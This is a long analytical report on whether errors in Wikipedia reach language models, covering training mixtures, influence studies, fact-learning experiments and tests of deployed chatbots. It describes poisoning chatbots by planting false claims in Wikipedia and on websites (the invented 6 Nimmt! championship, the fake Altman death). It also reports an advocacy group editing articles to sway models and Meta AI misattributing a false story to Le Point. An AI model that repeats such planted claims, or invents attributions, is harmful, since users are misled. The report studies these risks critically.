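Newer open corpora rely less on Wikipedia for quality filtering. Olmo 3 trained its quality classifier on chatbot conversations and on answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. OPEN-1B used existing web datasets, one of which had been filtered for educational content. Such filters may still favor encyclopedic writing, but that preference doesn't come from Wikipedia's citations.

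Wikipedia still has some influence on the selection of web text. *Apertus* notes that the developers of FineWeb-2, its main multilingual web dataset, used Wikipedia to find the most common words in each language, then filtered web pages using those words. Some researchers also add pages that Wikipedia cites to their training data. The 60-billion-token research mix included 4.44 billion tokens from "Wikiref", apparently a collection of such pages, which is more than it took from Wikipedia itself.

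### Mirrors, translations and imitators

The mixture tables also count only the Wikipedia text that developers added deliberately. Johnson and Lescak point out that Common Crawl includes Wikipedia's own pages. It can also include mirrors, which are websites that republish Wikipedia's articles. A model could therefore be trained on the same article from a dump, Wikipedia's website and several mirrors.

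Developers try to remove such copies. The researchers behind *Olmo 3* started with 38.7 billion web documents and found that 67% were exact duplicates. They then looked for near-identical documents, such as pages that differ only in their headers or footers. A standard way to compare two documents is to list the short sequences of words in each and calculate

J = (sequences in both) / (sequences in either)

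A mirror with a new header scores close to 1, so a program can find it easily. This second step removed 23% of the remaining documents.

From each group of near-identical documents, the researchers kept the one the crawler had visited most recently, which isn't always the most up-to-date version. If editors correct a year from 1931 to 1913, an old mirror is still nearly identical to the corrected article, and the program keeps the mirror if the crawler visited it last.

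The researchers applied these steps to web pages and added the Wikipedia dump separately, so one web copy of an article could remain alongside the version from the dump.

This kind of check misses translations because they share almost no word sequences with the original. Johnson and Lescak explain that many smaller editions give editors a tool for translating articles from other editions, often from English, while the English edition restricts the tool to a select few. An error in the English edition can therefore spread to several other languages. LLaMA's training data covered 20 editions and could have included the error in each of those languages.

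A paraphrase, such as the language school's post about rabbit meat, is just as hard to remove. Scientists pick up material from Wikipedia too. Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley tested this with an experiment in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017). They commissioned articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't cover, posted a randomly chosen half and held back the rest. They then compared the wording of later journal articles with that of both groups.

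The wording of the journal articles moved closer to the Wikipedia articles that Thompson and Hanley had posted than to the ones they had held back. They chose at random which articles to post, so a general change in what chemists were writing about can't easily explain the difference. They also estimated that about a third of the correlation between existing Wikipedia articles and later scientific papers was causal.

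This is good evidence that Wikipedia influences what scientists write, but Thompson and Hanley didn't plant errors, and a chemist might borrow a phrase from Wikipedia and still look up the boiling point somewhere else. The result matters for training data because academic documents are now a far larger source than Wikipedia, making up 13.6% of the Olmo 3 mix, more than 300 times as much as Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Even if only a small fraction of those papers repeat something from Wikipedia, that could be a lot of text.

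### Does every model train heavily on Wikipedia?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the data mixtures of their current models. OpenAI's table for GPT-3 is more than six years old, and the company may now use very different proportions.

Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that most releases of downloadable models give little more than a total token count. They publish an account of every source for their own model, Soofi S, which was trained on about 27 trillion tokens. One of the seven categories in their mix is "Academic & Wiki", so Wikipedia hasn't disappeared from very large corpora.

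*Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, is more typical. About 70% of the data came from a public collection by the chipmaker Nvidia, but the report states that its list of sources isn't exhaustive. The developers also adjusted the mixture continuously during training, so the starting proportions wouldn't show how much Wikipedia text the model was trained on.

Researchers have tried to infer undisclosed training mixtures from tokenizers, which companies often release. A common type of tokenizer starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair into a new token, so the order of the merges gives information about the text used to build it. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) applied this idea to LLaMA and estimated that 6.7% of the tokenizer's text came from Wikipedia, fairly close to the 4.5% that Meta reported for the model's training data. But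 it estimated 23.1% books and 11.3% web text, where Meta had reported 4.5% and 82%. Meta probably used different mixes for the tokenizer and the model. If other companies do the same, their tokenizers can't establish how much of their models' training data came from Wikipedia.

People who write about Wikipedia and AI often assume that Wikipedia counts heavily in training. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) write in *Small edits, large models* that Wikipedia "appears in nearly every major language model training corpus" and that developers weight it more heavily than web text. The first claim holds up well, even though the developers of OPEN-1B didn't add Wikipedia separately.

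The second claim is out of date as a general rule. It was clearly true of GPT-3, The Pile and LLaMA, but is barely true of Olmo 3. Brazilek and colleagues also cite Dolma, an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. *Dolma* (2024) lists 4.3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks out of 3,059 billion, or 0.14%. This figure gives the size of the source but not how often a developer chose to repeat it.

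To make up even 1% of a 15-trillion-token training run, English Wikipedia would have to appear about 40 times, and none of the published mixtures comes close to that. A company could also have a model rewrite each article in dozens of ways, which would add far more Wikipedia-derived text without repeating any of it word for word. Leading models almost certainly train on Wikipedia, and it is probably a tiny part of their training data, but outsiders can't tell whether a typical article appears once or twenty times.

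## Training experiments: whether an edit reaches the model

Researchers can use a training mixture to work out roughly how many times a typical article appears. To learn whether that is enough to change a model's answers, they have to change the training text and compare the resulting models, or estimate the effect of such a change.

Brazilek and colleagues did the most direct study of Wikipedia edits. They looked at the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a small volunteer group that adds sourced material on animal welfare to articles about supermarkets, restaurant chains, politicians and similar subjects. The group had made 125 edits on 115 pages. The experiments support a much narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that these edits have already changed how leading language models handle animal welfare.

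### Three ways to measure influence

Their first method is a form of data attribution, which estimates how much a training document influenced a model's output. For any text, a training program can calculate how to adjust each weight to make that text more probable. The text's gradient is essentially this list of adjustments. If a document and a question have similar gradients, training on the document should also make the question's text more probable. A simple measure of similarity is

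similarity = (g_d · g_q) / (|g_d| |g_q|)

where g_d and g_q are the gradients of the document and the question. It equals 1 if both call for the same adjustments and is close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Brazilek and colleagues applied TrackStar, a program that adds several corrections to this formula, to Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They took 36 sections on animal welfare and paired each with a section on something else, such as company history, from the same article. They ranked all 72 sections by their similarity to 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 general questions about the same companies and people. By chance, the animal welfare sections would take 50% of the top five places. They took 68.0% for the animal welfare questions and 51.7% for the general ones.

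The second method, MAGIC, estimates how much a model's loss on a question would change if a document were missing from training. It does this by working backward through the recorded training steps. The researchers took a smaller model that was already trained, Llama 3.2 1B, and fine-tuned it, or trained it a little further, on 236 documents: 118 passages from the group's edits and 118 random chunks of Wikipedia. In each of five random training orders, the ten most influential documents for the animal welfare questions were all edits, compared with four to six of the top ten for the general questions.

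For the third method, they fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the edits and another on the random chunks, and measured each copy's perplexity on both kinds of text. Perplexity is

perplexity = e^L

where L is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones. Lower is better.

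| Llama 3.2 1B | Perplexity on animal welfare text | Perplexity on control text |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the control text | 12.4 | 11.4 |

### What the results support

The TrackStar result doesn't depend on whether Llama 3.1 trained on the edits, because the same calculation can be run on text the model has never seen. The result shows that passages about animal welfare have gradients similar to those of questions about animal welfare, as expected. The 36 pairs came from 31 articles, so a question about one supermarket usually had only one or two relevant sections to match. Most of the top five matches must have come from articles about other companies.

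A high rank also isn't evidence that a model got a fact from a document. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), the paper that introduced TrackStar, distinguishes documents that state a fact from documents that change the model's prediction of it. These two groups overlap more as models improve. But even in the largest model tested, the documents TrackStar ranked highest changed the prediction much more than documents that stated the fact.

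MAGIC comes closer to measuring cause and effect, but the comparison favors the edits, because a random chunk of Wikipedia was unlikely to help a model predict a question about a supermarket's policy on hens. A fairer control would be animal welfare text written by other people, which Brazilek and colleagues suggest for future work. Their claim that the edits had no effect on unrelated questions is slightly too strong. The average effect on general questions was 6 to 30 times smaller, but still statistically significant in four of the five runs.

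The perplexity figures show that a model gets better at predicting the kind of text it trains on. Compared with the original model, fine-tuning on the edits cut perplexity on animal welfare text by 29%, and fine-tuning on random chunks cut perplexity on those chunks by 26%, so the improvement was not specific to the edits. It is also unclear how much the model learned beyond the exact wording, because the paper's abstract describes the test text as "held-out" (not used in training), but the methods section describes testing on the same two sets of text used for training.

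The edits made up half of the training documents in the second experiment and all of them for one model in the third. In the main stage of Olmo 3's training, all of Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04% of the training data. A direct test would be to train two models from scratch on the same full-sized corpus, one with the edits and one without, and ask both the same questions, but this would be very expensive.

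The researchers acknowledge that none of the three methods measures what a chatbot says. A model's perplexity could fall because it has learned that "cage" often comes before "free", without learning which supermarket promised what. The edits were also accurate, as far as anyone reports, so the study doesn't test the effect of errors. Training would lower the loss on a false edit in the same way, but other websites are more likely to contradict a false edit.

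The edits that consistently ranked near the top contained specific commitments, organizations and years. For example, a section on a restaurant group's plan to phase out eggs from caged hens made the top ten in four of the five runs. Brief statements of a politician's position usually ranked low. If this pattern also holds for errors, a precise wrong date would influence a model more than a vague wrong impression.

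The researchers disclose that they work for animal welfare research organizations, and one of them belongs to the group whose edits they studied. They present Wikipedia editing as a cheap way for advocates to influence AI, so they had reason to hope for a positive result.

### Whether the effect survives in larger models

Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect would shrink only by a factor of two to five in a leading model. They start from the idea that one document's influence falls in proportion to the total amount of training text. They assume 1 trillion tokens for their small model and 15 trillion for a leading one, which would make the influence 15 times smaller. They then divide by three because developers upweight Wikipedia, and by three again because models make several passes over it:

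15 / (3 × 3) ≈ 1.7

But upweighting a source by a factor of three usually means making three passes over it, as The Pile's developers did, so the calculation counts the same repetition twice. Counting it once gives a factor of 5. With Olmo 3's 0.68 passes, the factor is 15 / 0.68, or about 22, which is within the range of 15 to 30 that the researchers reject.

A bigger problem is that the study measured influence within a fine-tuning run of 236 documents, not within a training run of 1 trillion tokens. No multiplier for the larger kind of run can turn the study's result into a prediction about a leading model.

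They also argue that news stories and press releases reinforce the edits by repeating much of their content. This repetition makes a model more likely to learn about a supermarket's broken promise, but it also makes the Wikipedia edit less important. If a hundred other pages report the broken promise, a model would probably learn about it without the edit.

They add that larger models memorize more of their training data. Other researchers' experiments support this but also show that a small model's behavior can be a poor predictor of a large model's.

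Finally, they argue that the edits sit inside longer articles about well-known companies, so a model could learn to associate those companies with animal welfare. That is plausible, but they ran their experiments on the edited passages without the rest of the articles, so they didn't test it.

### How often a fact has to appear

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25% of questions that had around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

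These counts overstate how many documents give the answer. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, only a third of the "relevant" documents contained enough information to answer the question, so a count of ten might include only three or four that do.

People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents about them, so rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those that had only a few, because the first model had mostly failed to learn those answers. This suggests that one obscure page is unlikely to influence a model.

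The percentages are out of date because the models are old and developers now train on far more text, but the reason for the pattern probably still holds. For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training partly trained OLMo models, predecessors of Olmo 3, and added passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. The models trained on one copy of a passage, ten identical copies, or ten paraphrases, with 100 training steps between appearances.

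After each appearance, the probability of the right answer jumped, and then it drifted back down as training continued on other text. If R is the share of the gain that remains, then between steps t₁ and t₂

change in R ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

so the model loses the same amount each time the number of steps since the last appearance doubles. Identical copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases, but the model also forgot them faster. By step 2,000, both had left it with about the same improvement. The larger model, with 7 billion weights, gained more from each appearance than the one with 1 billion.

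Chang and colleagues hypothesize that there is a "learnability threshold". If a fact comes up again before the last gain has faded, the gains add up until the model can state it. If the gaps between appearances are longer, the model never learns the fact, however long training lasts. This would explain why models miss rare facts. An article that appears once or three times in trillions of tokens has very long gaps.

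Training on Wikipedia late could make up for some of this. The developers of Apertus saved their Wikipedia dataset for the last stage of training, which left the model less time to forget it. Developers also usually make smaller adjustments to the weights late in training, and Chang and colleagues found that this slows forgetting.

What a model learns can also depend on the share of its training data that contains the facts, not only on how often they appear. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. A model with 410 million weights learned almost nothing about the people when biographies made up 30% of the mix, but got about 80% of the facts right when they made up 40%. When biographies made up 20% of the mix, a model with 70 million weights still learned almost nothing after each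 biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and training uses it for whatever lowers the loss most, so a fact that makes up too small a share of the training text isn't learned. Adding unrelated text can therefore keep a small model from learning a fact, even if the fact appears just as many times. The necessary share falls as models grow, so a large model may easily learn a fact that a small one doesn't. Gu and colleagues warn that tests on small models may therefore be a poor guide to larger ones, which undermines any attempt to scale up the animal welfare results by a simple factor.

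### Whether models favor reliable sources

Wikipedia might influence a model more than its share of the training text would suggest if models learn to treat it as a good source. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a similar effect with invented biographies. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, a model stored about one-twentieth as much of the useful information as it did without the junk, even though each useful fact appeared 100 times in both cases. When the researchers put a special marker at the start of each useful document, the model stored about half as much as it did without the junk. They compare the marker to adding "wikipedia.org" to every Wikipedia paragraph.

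The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people, most of whom never came up during training. These biographies weren't false, so the marker showed which facts would come up again, regardless of whether they were true. A "wikipedia.org" label could therefore help a model store Wikipedia's mistakes along with everything else.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to testing reliability. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra, and fine-tuned a model in two stages:

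1. The model trained on questions and answers about the strings, along with definitions saying who each string stood for. Definitions that began with one random tag always fit the answers. Definitions that began with another tag never did.
2. The model trained on definitions of new strings, some with each tag, but with no questions or answers to show which were right.

The model then answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions had the tag that was reliable in the first stage. It had learned to take in more from one source than from another. The effect was small. It grew with model size but weakened when the researchers processed more examples at once, as developers do in full-scale training. The researchers used only toy data and don't fully explain the effect. In one test, the model did better with definitions that had a completely new tag than with those that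 had the reliable one.

*The SMeL Test* (2025), a paper on media literacy in language models, points out that developers usually train models on documents without labeling their sources, so a model has to tell sources apart mainly by style. Style does seem to matter. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned a model on conflicting facts about 1,000 invented people, with five texts for each version. After training, the model gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the social media version 60.7% of the time overall and 77.6% of the time for birth dates. It gave properly spelled text a higher probability than misspelled text 59.5% of the time.

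Li and colleagues think that models learn which kinds of text usually agree with the rest of the data. To test this, they attributed claims to made-up newspapers and arranged for one group of papers to agree with the other training texts more often. The model then favored that group's claims about new people. Wikipedia's text is formal, mostly well spelled and usually in agreement with other sources. A wrong date there would probably have an advantage over a correct date in a forum post, though nobody in these studies tested Wikipedia itself. (Which source a model follows when it gets conflicting passages while answering, the subject of *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), is a separate question.)

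### Training on documents that contradict each other

Defenders of training on the open web might hope that errors cancel out. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found that this depends on whether the errors agree with one another. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was

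share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false))

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the program for generating errors could have produced. A model that simply reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

A model with 86 million weights scored 59.0% when the wrong solutions contained random mistakes, but only 48.8%, no better than copying the frequencies, when they all followed the same false rule. The contrast held in models with up to about 3 billion weights. The correct answer did have some advantage over one false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, and Krestnikov can't fully explain why.

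Random errors are also less likely to become a model's top answer, because the wrong documents disagree with each other. Suppose four documents give 1913 as the year a bridge opened, and four others each give a different wrong year. A model that copies these frequencies gives 1913 a probability of 50% and each wrong year 12.5%, so its top answer is right. If the four wrong documents all give 1931, the two years tie at 50%. Wrong dates copied from Wikipedia all match in this way, unlike dates that people misremember independently, which tend to differ.

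Krestnikov also tried this on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, making a second version of each in which every "France" became "Japan", every "Paris" became "Tokyo", and so on. Models trained on an even mix of both versions gave the true version of new paragraphs a higher probability only 46% to 49% of the time.

When errors are consistent with one another, their frequency in the training text mostly determines whether the model favors them. In the mathematics experiments, when solutions that followed the false rule made up 60% of the text, the model favored them in 72% of problems. When they made up 80%, it favored them in 90%.

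These models started with no knowledge, so they knew nothing that contradicted the false rule. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) took finished models that already knew the right answers and trained them further on true and false versions of 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France. When 10% of the new texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half the texts were false, and passed 55% when 90% or more were. Prior knowledge gave the models some protection, but less than these figures suggest, because roughly another 30% of the answers matched neither the true nor the false version. The test was also much harsher than ordinary retraining, because the new texts covered only these 52 facts.

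Frequency matters more in some models than in others. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) used 50 invented pairs of people and varied how often each member of a pair appeared with certain facts during further training. In all nine runs, more exposure to a person made the model more likely to favor that person later, but the effect was about ten times larger in Ministral than in a Llama model.

### Two errors

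The hoax article about a composer named Jacob Isaacson is one of the very few pages that mention him. A model might train on it once or a few times. Experiments on rare facts suggest that most models of a few years ago would have learned little or nothing about him. A large recent model is more likely to learn about him, especially if its developers used Wikipedia late in training or had another model rewrite the articles in several ways. Anything it learned would be false, because no other page says that Isaacson never existed.

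Now suppose a dump catches Wikipedia's article on World War I when it says that the war ended in 1922. If n web pages say 1918 and the Wikipedia article counts as much as k of them, 1922 makes up

k / (k + n)

of the mentions. Under GPT-3's mixture, k was nearly 8, so a hundred correct pages would hold 1922 to about 7%. Under Olmo 3's, k was about 1.2, and 1922 would make up about 1%. The real number of pages is far more than a hundred. Wikipedia's formal style might help 1922 slightly, but in the experiments, style produced only a modest preference when both versions appeared equally often. A model would almost certainly still learn 1918.

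The error in the Casio F-91W's launch date falls between these two cases, and errors like it are probably the most likely to reach a model. News outlets repeated Wikipedia's wrong year, so a model would have trained on it many times, in different words and in a style that models tend to favor. Few people write about when a cheap watch came out, so the right year may not have appeared on many pages.

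## Tests of deployed chatbots

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a Wikipedia error it never learned in training if it retrieves the page while the error is there. The most realistic test is to put a false statement online and ask chatbots about it, but researchers who do this control very little of what the chatbots find. They get cleaner results by giving a model two conflicting documents and changing only the source labels.

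### An invented championship

In late April 2026 Ron Stoner, who writes about computer security, described planting a false claim in Wikipedia. Stoner put up a website with a made-up press release about winning the world championship of 6 Nimmt!, a real German card game that, as far as Stoner knows, has no world championship. Stoner also added a paragraph about the win to Wikipedia's article on the game, citing the website. When Stoner asked "a few" chatbots who the world champion was, several repeated the false claim.

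Stoner says the paragraph stayed up for more than a year, from early 2025 until minutes after the post about it came out. As with the hoax about the composer Jacob Isaacson, the sourcing rules allowed any editor to delete the paragraph, but probably no reader had a reason to doubt it.

Stoner calls the trick circular citation, but here the website came before the Wikipedia edit. An editor who followed the footnote would have found a press release by the supposed champion rather than an article in a respectable newspaper.

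The demonstration shows that this can happen, but not how often. Stoner reports only a few answers to one question, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next day.

There was also no control, so we can't tell how much the Wikipedia edit contributed, if anything. In a comment on SEJeff's *I won a championship that doesn't exist*, a Hacker News thread about Stoner's post, the programmer Simon Willison described naming a whale "Teresa T" in September 2024 with only a blog entry and a video caption. For a few weeks, chatbots with search gave that as the whale's name. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes a journalist who claimed on a personal website to be the best hot-dog eater in tech journalism, citing an invented contest. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours, and the journalist doesn't mention editing Wikipedia.

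To isolate Wikipedia's contribution, someone would have to invent dozens of championships and give some only a website, some only a Wikipedia paragraph, some both and some neither. That would mean vandalizing Wikipedia on a large scale. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes more systematic evidence from a Cornell preprint, which found that text posted on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia can sway AI research tools.

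Stoner also chose an easy question and acknowledges this in the post. Nobody had published another name for the champion, so the chatbots could find no competing answer. A person searching for the champion would have found the same two pages and might well have believed them. Getting a chatbot to name the wrong winner of the football World Cup would be much harder.

Stoner also predicts that the fake title will be "absorbed into the weights of every frontier model trained after the scrape". The demonstration doesn't test this, because the chatbots could have found the answer by searching. In the training experiments on rare facts, models often learned nothing from a single page. Later models will also train on Stoner's confession and the discussion of it, which probably amount to more text than the two original pages. A future model that learns anything about the championship could easily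 learn that it was a hoax.

Schneier's title has the same problem. A chatbot that repeats a web page within a day has almost certainly retrieved it, since developers don't train a new model that quickly.

### Sam Altman's false death notice

At 09:47 UTC on August 12, 2026, someone rewrote the opening of Wikipedia's article on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to say that he had been assassinated in Seattle that day. Another editor reverted the change at 10:29. Google's search results nevertheless gave August 12 as the date of Altman's death, according to tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died*.

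Onyx Digital's *The correction runs on a different clock* states that the false date was reverted after 41 minutes and that Google's panel picked it up "in that window". *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life* (Kolbe, Bri and colleagues, 2026) gives 42 minutes, which fits the two timestamps. Both figures measure how long the edit stood on Wikipedia, and nobody outside Google knows how long Google took to display it. The earliest time tbreak gives for the panel is that of a screenshot posted at 12:36, more than two hours after the revert.

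The claim is probably half right. The next false death date that tbreak records on Wikipedia appeared at 12:39, three minutes after the screenshot. If Google's software took the date from the article, it must have done so before 10:29, but the panel could have started showing it at any time up to 12:36. There is also no public record of when the date disappeared.

Google confirmed the mistake the same day and said that no employee had made the change. *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead* (McNeal, 2026) reproduces the company's statement, in which Google blamed people who "vandalize public info sources" but didn't name Wikipedia. The timing makes Wikipedia by far the most likely source.

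The date appeared in a Google knowledge panel, and no chatbot was involved. A knowledge panel is a box of facts beside or above the search results, which Google's software fills automatically from a database of public information. The panel gave Altman's date of death while also describing him as the current CEO of OpenAI, and evidently nothing in the system checked whether both could be true. NDTV's *Google Blames Wikipedia for Linking California GOP to Nazism* describes an earlier case, from 2018, in which Google's information box listed "Nazism" as an ideology of the California Republican Party after an anonymous user had added it to Wikipedia, where it stayed for a week.

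Onyx Digital looked for a language model that repeated the false report of Altman's death after it was removed from Wikipedia, and found none. It also checked reports that vandals had done the same to another AI executive's article the next day, but found no such edit in six months of the article's history. The story seems to have started with a headline in Business Insider's Indian edition that grouped the two executives together. A Wikipedia editor could have cited that headline as a source for the vandalism, even though it never happened.

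AI-generated answers can report false deaths even when Wikipedia is not the source of the error. In June 2026, according to Onyx Digital, DuckDuckGo's AI answer tool stated that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. It had combined a Reddit hoax, a fake local news site and a real report of a rabies death in Ohio.

Altman's case and Stoner's are almost opposites, and some arithmetic explains why. Suppose a system copies an article once every T minutes, at a moment unrelated to the edits, and an error stands for d minutes. If d is less than T, the chance that the system copies the error is

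p = d / T

An error that lasts 42 minutes, as Altman's did, has a 70% chance of being picked up by a system that copies the page every hour, a 2.9% chance with daily copies, and a 0.1% chance with a monthly dump. These intervals are illustrative, since Google doesn't publish its own. Stoner's paragraph would have been in every monthly dump for more than a year. Errors on famous pages therefore mostly affect systems that copy pages often, while errors on obscure pages can last long enough to get into training data.

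### Which sources models follow

Real web pages differ in wording, length and search rank as well as source. To isolate the effect of the source, *Whose Facts Win?* used 7,440 pairs of fact tables about fictional people, buildings and products. The tables in each pair disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality. The study asked 13 open models which answer was right, first with no sources named and then with an invented source on each table, such as "The Melvidra Herald" or a random social media username.

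They measured the effect of the labels as

preference = P(A | with labels) − P(A | without labels)

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the answer in table A. If a model is split 50–50 without labels and gives A 60% when a government agency is the source for A and a social media user is the source for B, its preference for the government is 10 percentage points. The researchers ran every pair in both orders, because models often favor whichever option comes first.

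All 13 models favored a fact with a source over the same kind of fact without one. Overall, they ranked government agencies highest, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven ranked both agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Age, gender and academic titles had only weak effects.

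Many of the models picked an answer even when they could have declined. Two tables with no sources give no grounds for choosing between them, so "can't be answered" would be the sensible reply. When the researchers added that option, the three OLMo-2 models gave it an average probability of 1% or less, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave it 59%.

Wikipedia wasn't one of the source types, and it isn't obvious where it would rank. It is a well-known institution, but anonymous individuals write its text, so it resembles the sources at both ends of the ranking.

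*The SMeL Test* does include Wikipedia. Its researchers used GPT-4o to write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven sources, which they listed in roughly descending order of trustworthiness:

1. Encyclopaedia Britannica
2. The New York Times
3. Wikipedia
4. Reddit
5. 4chan, an anonymous forum
6. fanfiction.net, a site for amateur fiction
7. rambling documents with no known author

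The researchers ranked Wikipedia third based on their own judgment. They measured how often models copied from sources they shouldn't have used, not how models rank Wikipedia.

In one task, models got 16 documents, of which only one answered the question, and that one was untrustworthy. They were told to ignore dubious sources and abstain if unsure. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most failed almost every time. In another task, models also got a reliable document with a slightly different answer. For example, an encyclopedia entry gave an agency's budget as $11 billion, while a character in a short story remembered reading that it was $9.5 billion. Models did much better on this task, especially "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

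*The SMeL Test* provides the best controlled evidence on why Stoner's trick worked. The models it tested did worst when they had one dubious claim and nothing to compare it with, which was also the chatbots' situation. Stoner would probably have had a harder time fooling them if a reliable page had named a different champion.

When asked, all the models could correctly say which sources were better, but they still copied from the bad ones. The researchers also tested 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, after inserting a contradiction about a harmless detail, such as the color of someone's shirt. The models generally did worse on these pairs, perhaps because a fake news story reads much more like Reuters than a 4chan post does. A false sentence on Wikipedia is even harder to detect, because it has the same style and web address as the true sentences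 around it.

Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are now well behind the best chatbots. Reasoning helped so much in *The SMeL Test* that current models would probably score better.

### Labels and track records

A single ranking of sources may not predict which claims a model finds credible, because the same source label can make one claim seem more credible and another less. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on meaningless New Age statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier study had rated the statements as more credible when they came from the scientist, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. Guan had each model answer both as itself and as a particular participant from that study. In ten of the twelve combinations, the models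 rated the spiritual leader as more credible. When Guan rewrote the statements with words like "entropy" and "decoherence", ten of the twelve favored the scientist, although the new statements were equally meaningless. The result is narrow because Guan used only two statements of each type, but it suggests that a model could give Wikipedia a lot of weight on a date and less on, for example, a medical dose.

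In another experiment, on reliability, Guan described two villagers who each forecast a river's level every week for twenty weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times, no better than chance. All six models gave more credence to a new forecast when it came from the better forecaster, by 15.5 to 41.1 points out of 100. Five of the six also gave that villager extra credence on other natural questions, such as whether goat pens were causing a fever, but almost none on claims about spirits.

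Models can therefore use a track record when it is included in their input. A chatbot that retrieves a Wikipedia article usually gets the text without its history, so it can't take into account whether a paragraph's author ever edited anything else or whether an earlier version differed. Few human readers look up this information, although they could do so in a minute.

Guan also describes *Learn2Discern*, a 2026 benchmark that uses real news outlets with independent reliability ratings. It separates two faults: misjudging how reliable an outlet is, and judging it correctly but failing to act on that judgment. *The SMeL Test* found the second fault, and telling a model which sources are good wouldn't be enough to fix it.

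### Repetition against credibility

Repetition can override a model's preference for credible sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, models that favored a newspaper or a government agency could switch to the less credible source when its claim appeared more than once, even though the repetition added no evidence.

Fine-tuning removed up to 79.2% of the models' bias toward repeated claims, while the models kept at least 72.5% of their original source preferences. Fine-tuning also worked for types of source that weren't in the training data used for it.

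Repetition is a particular problem for errors that started on Wikipedia, because other sites freely copy its text. Suppose a chatbot searches for the launch date of the Casio F-91W and retrieves the manufacturer's page, which gives 1989, and four articles that took 1991 from the old version of the Wikipedia article. The manufacturer is the best source and the only independent one. A model would answer 1989 if it went by credibility, but 1991 if it counted passages. These experiments suggest that models do some of each, but they used invented facts and made the model choose between two options, so they don't show which answer a particular chatbot would give.

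### State propaganda and fact checks

Chatbots did well in the largest of the recent tests on false claims already in circulation. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, researchers at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, picked 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" about a monastery that Russia had shelled. In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access.

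On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened by rejecting the claim, accurately analyzed the claim or its sources, and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find any official confirmation.

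Six chatbots and 30 questions make 180 answers. If these were all independent, the 95% margin of error on 75% would be

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 180) = 6.3 percentage points

The answers covered only 15 stories, and chatbots that search the same web will tend to get the same ones right or wrong. In the worst case, where the twelve answers about each story are either all right or all wrong, the margin of error is 22 points. The chatbots did fairly well as a group, but small differences between them wouldn't mean much.

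NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results. It counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots left false stories completely unchallenged less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, and Bing's debunked fewer than half. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the answers counted as failures included useful context.

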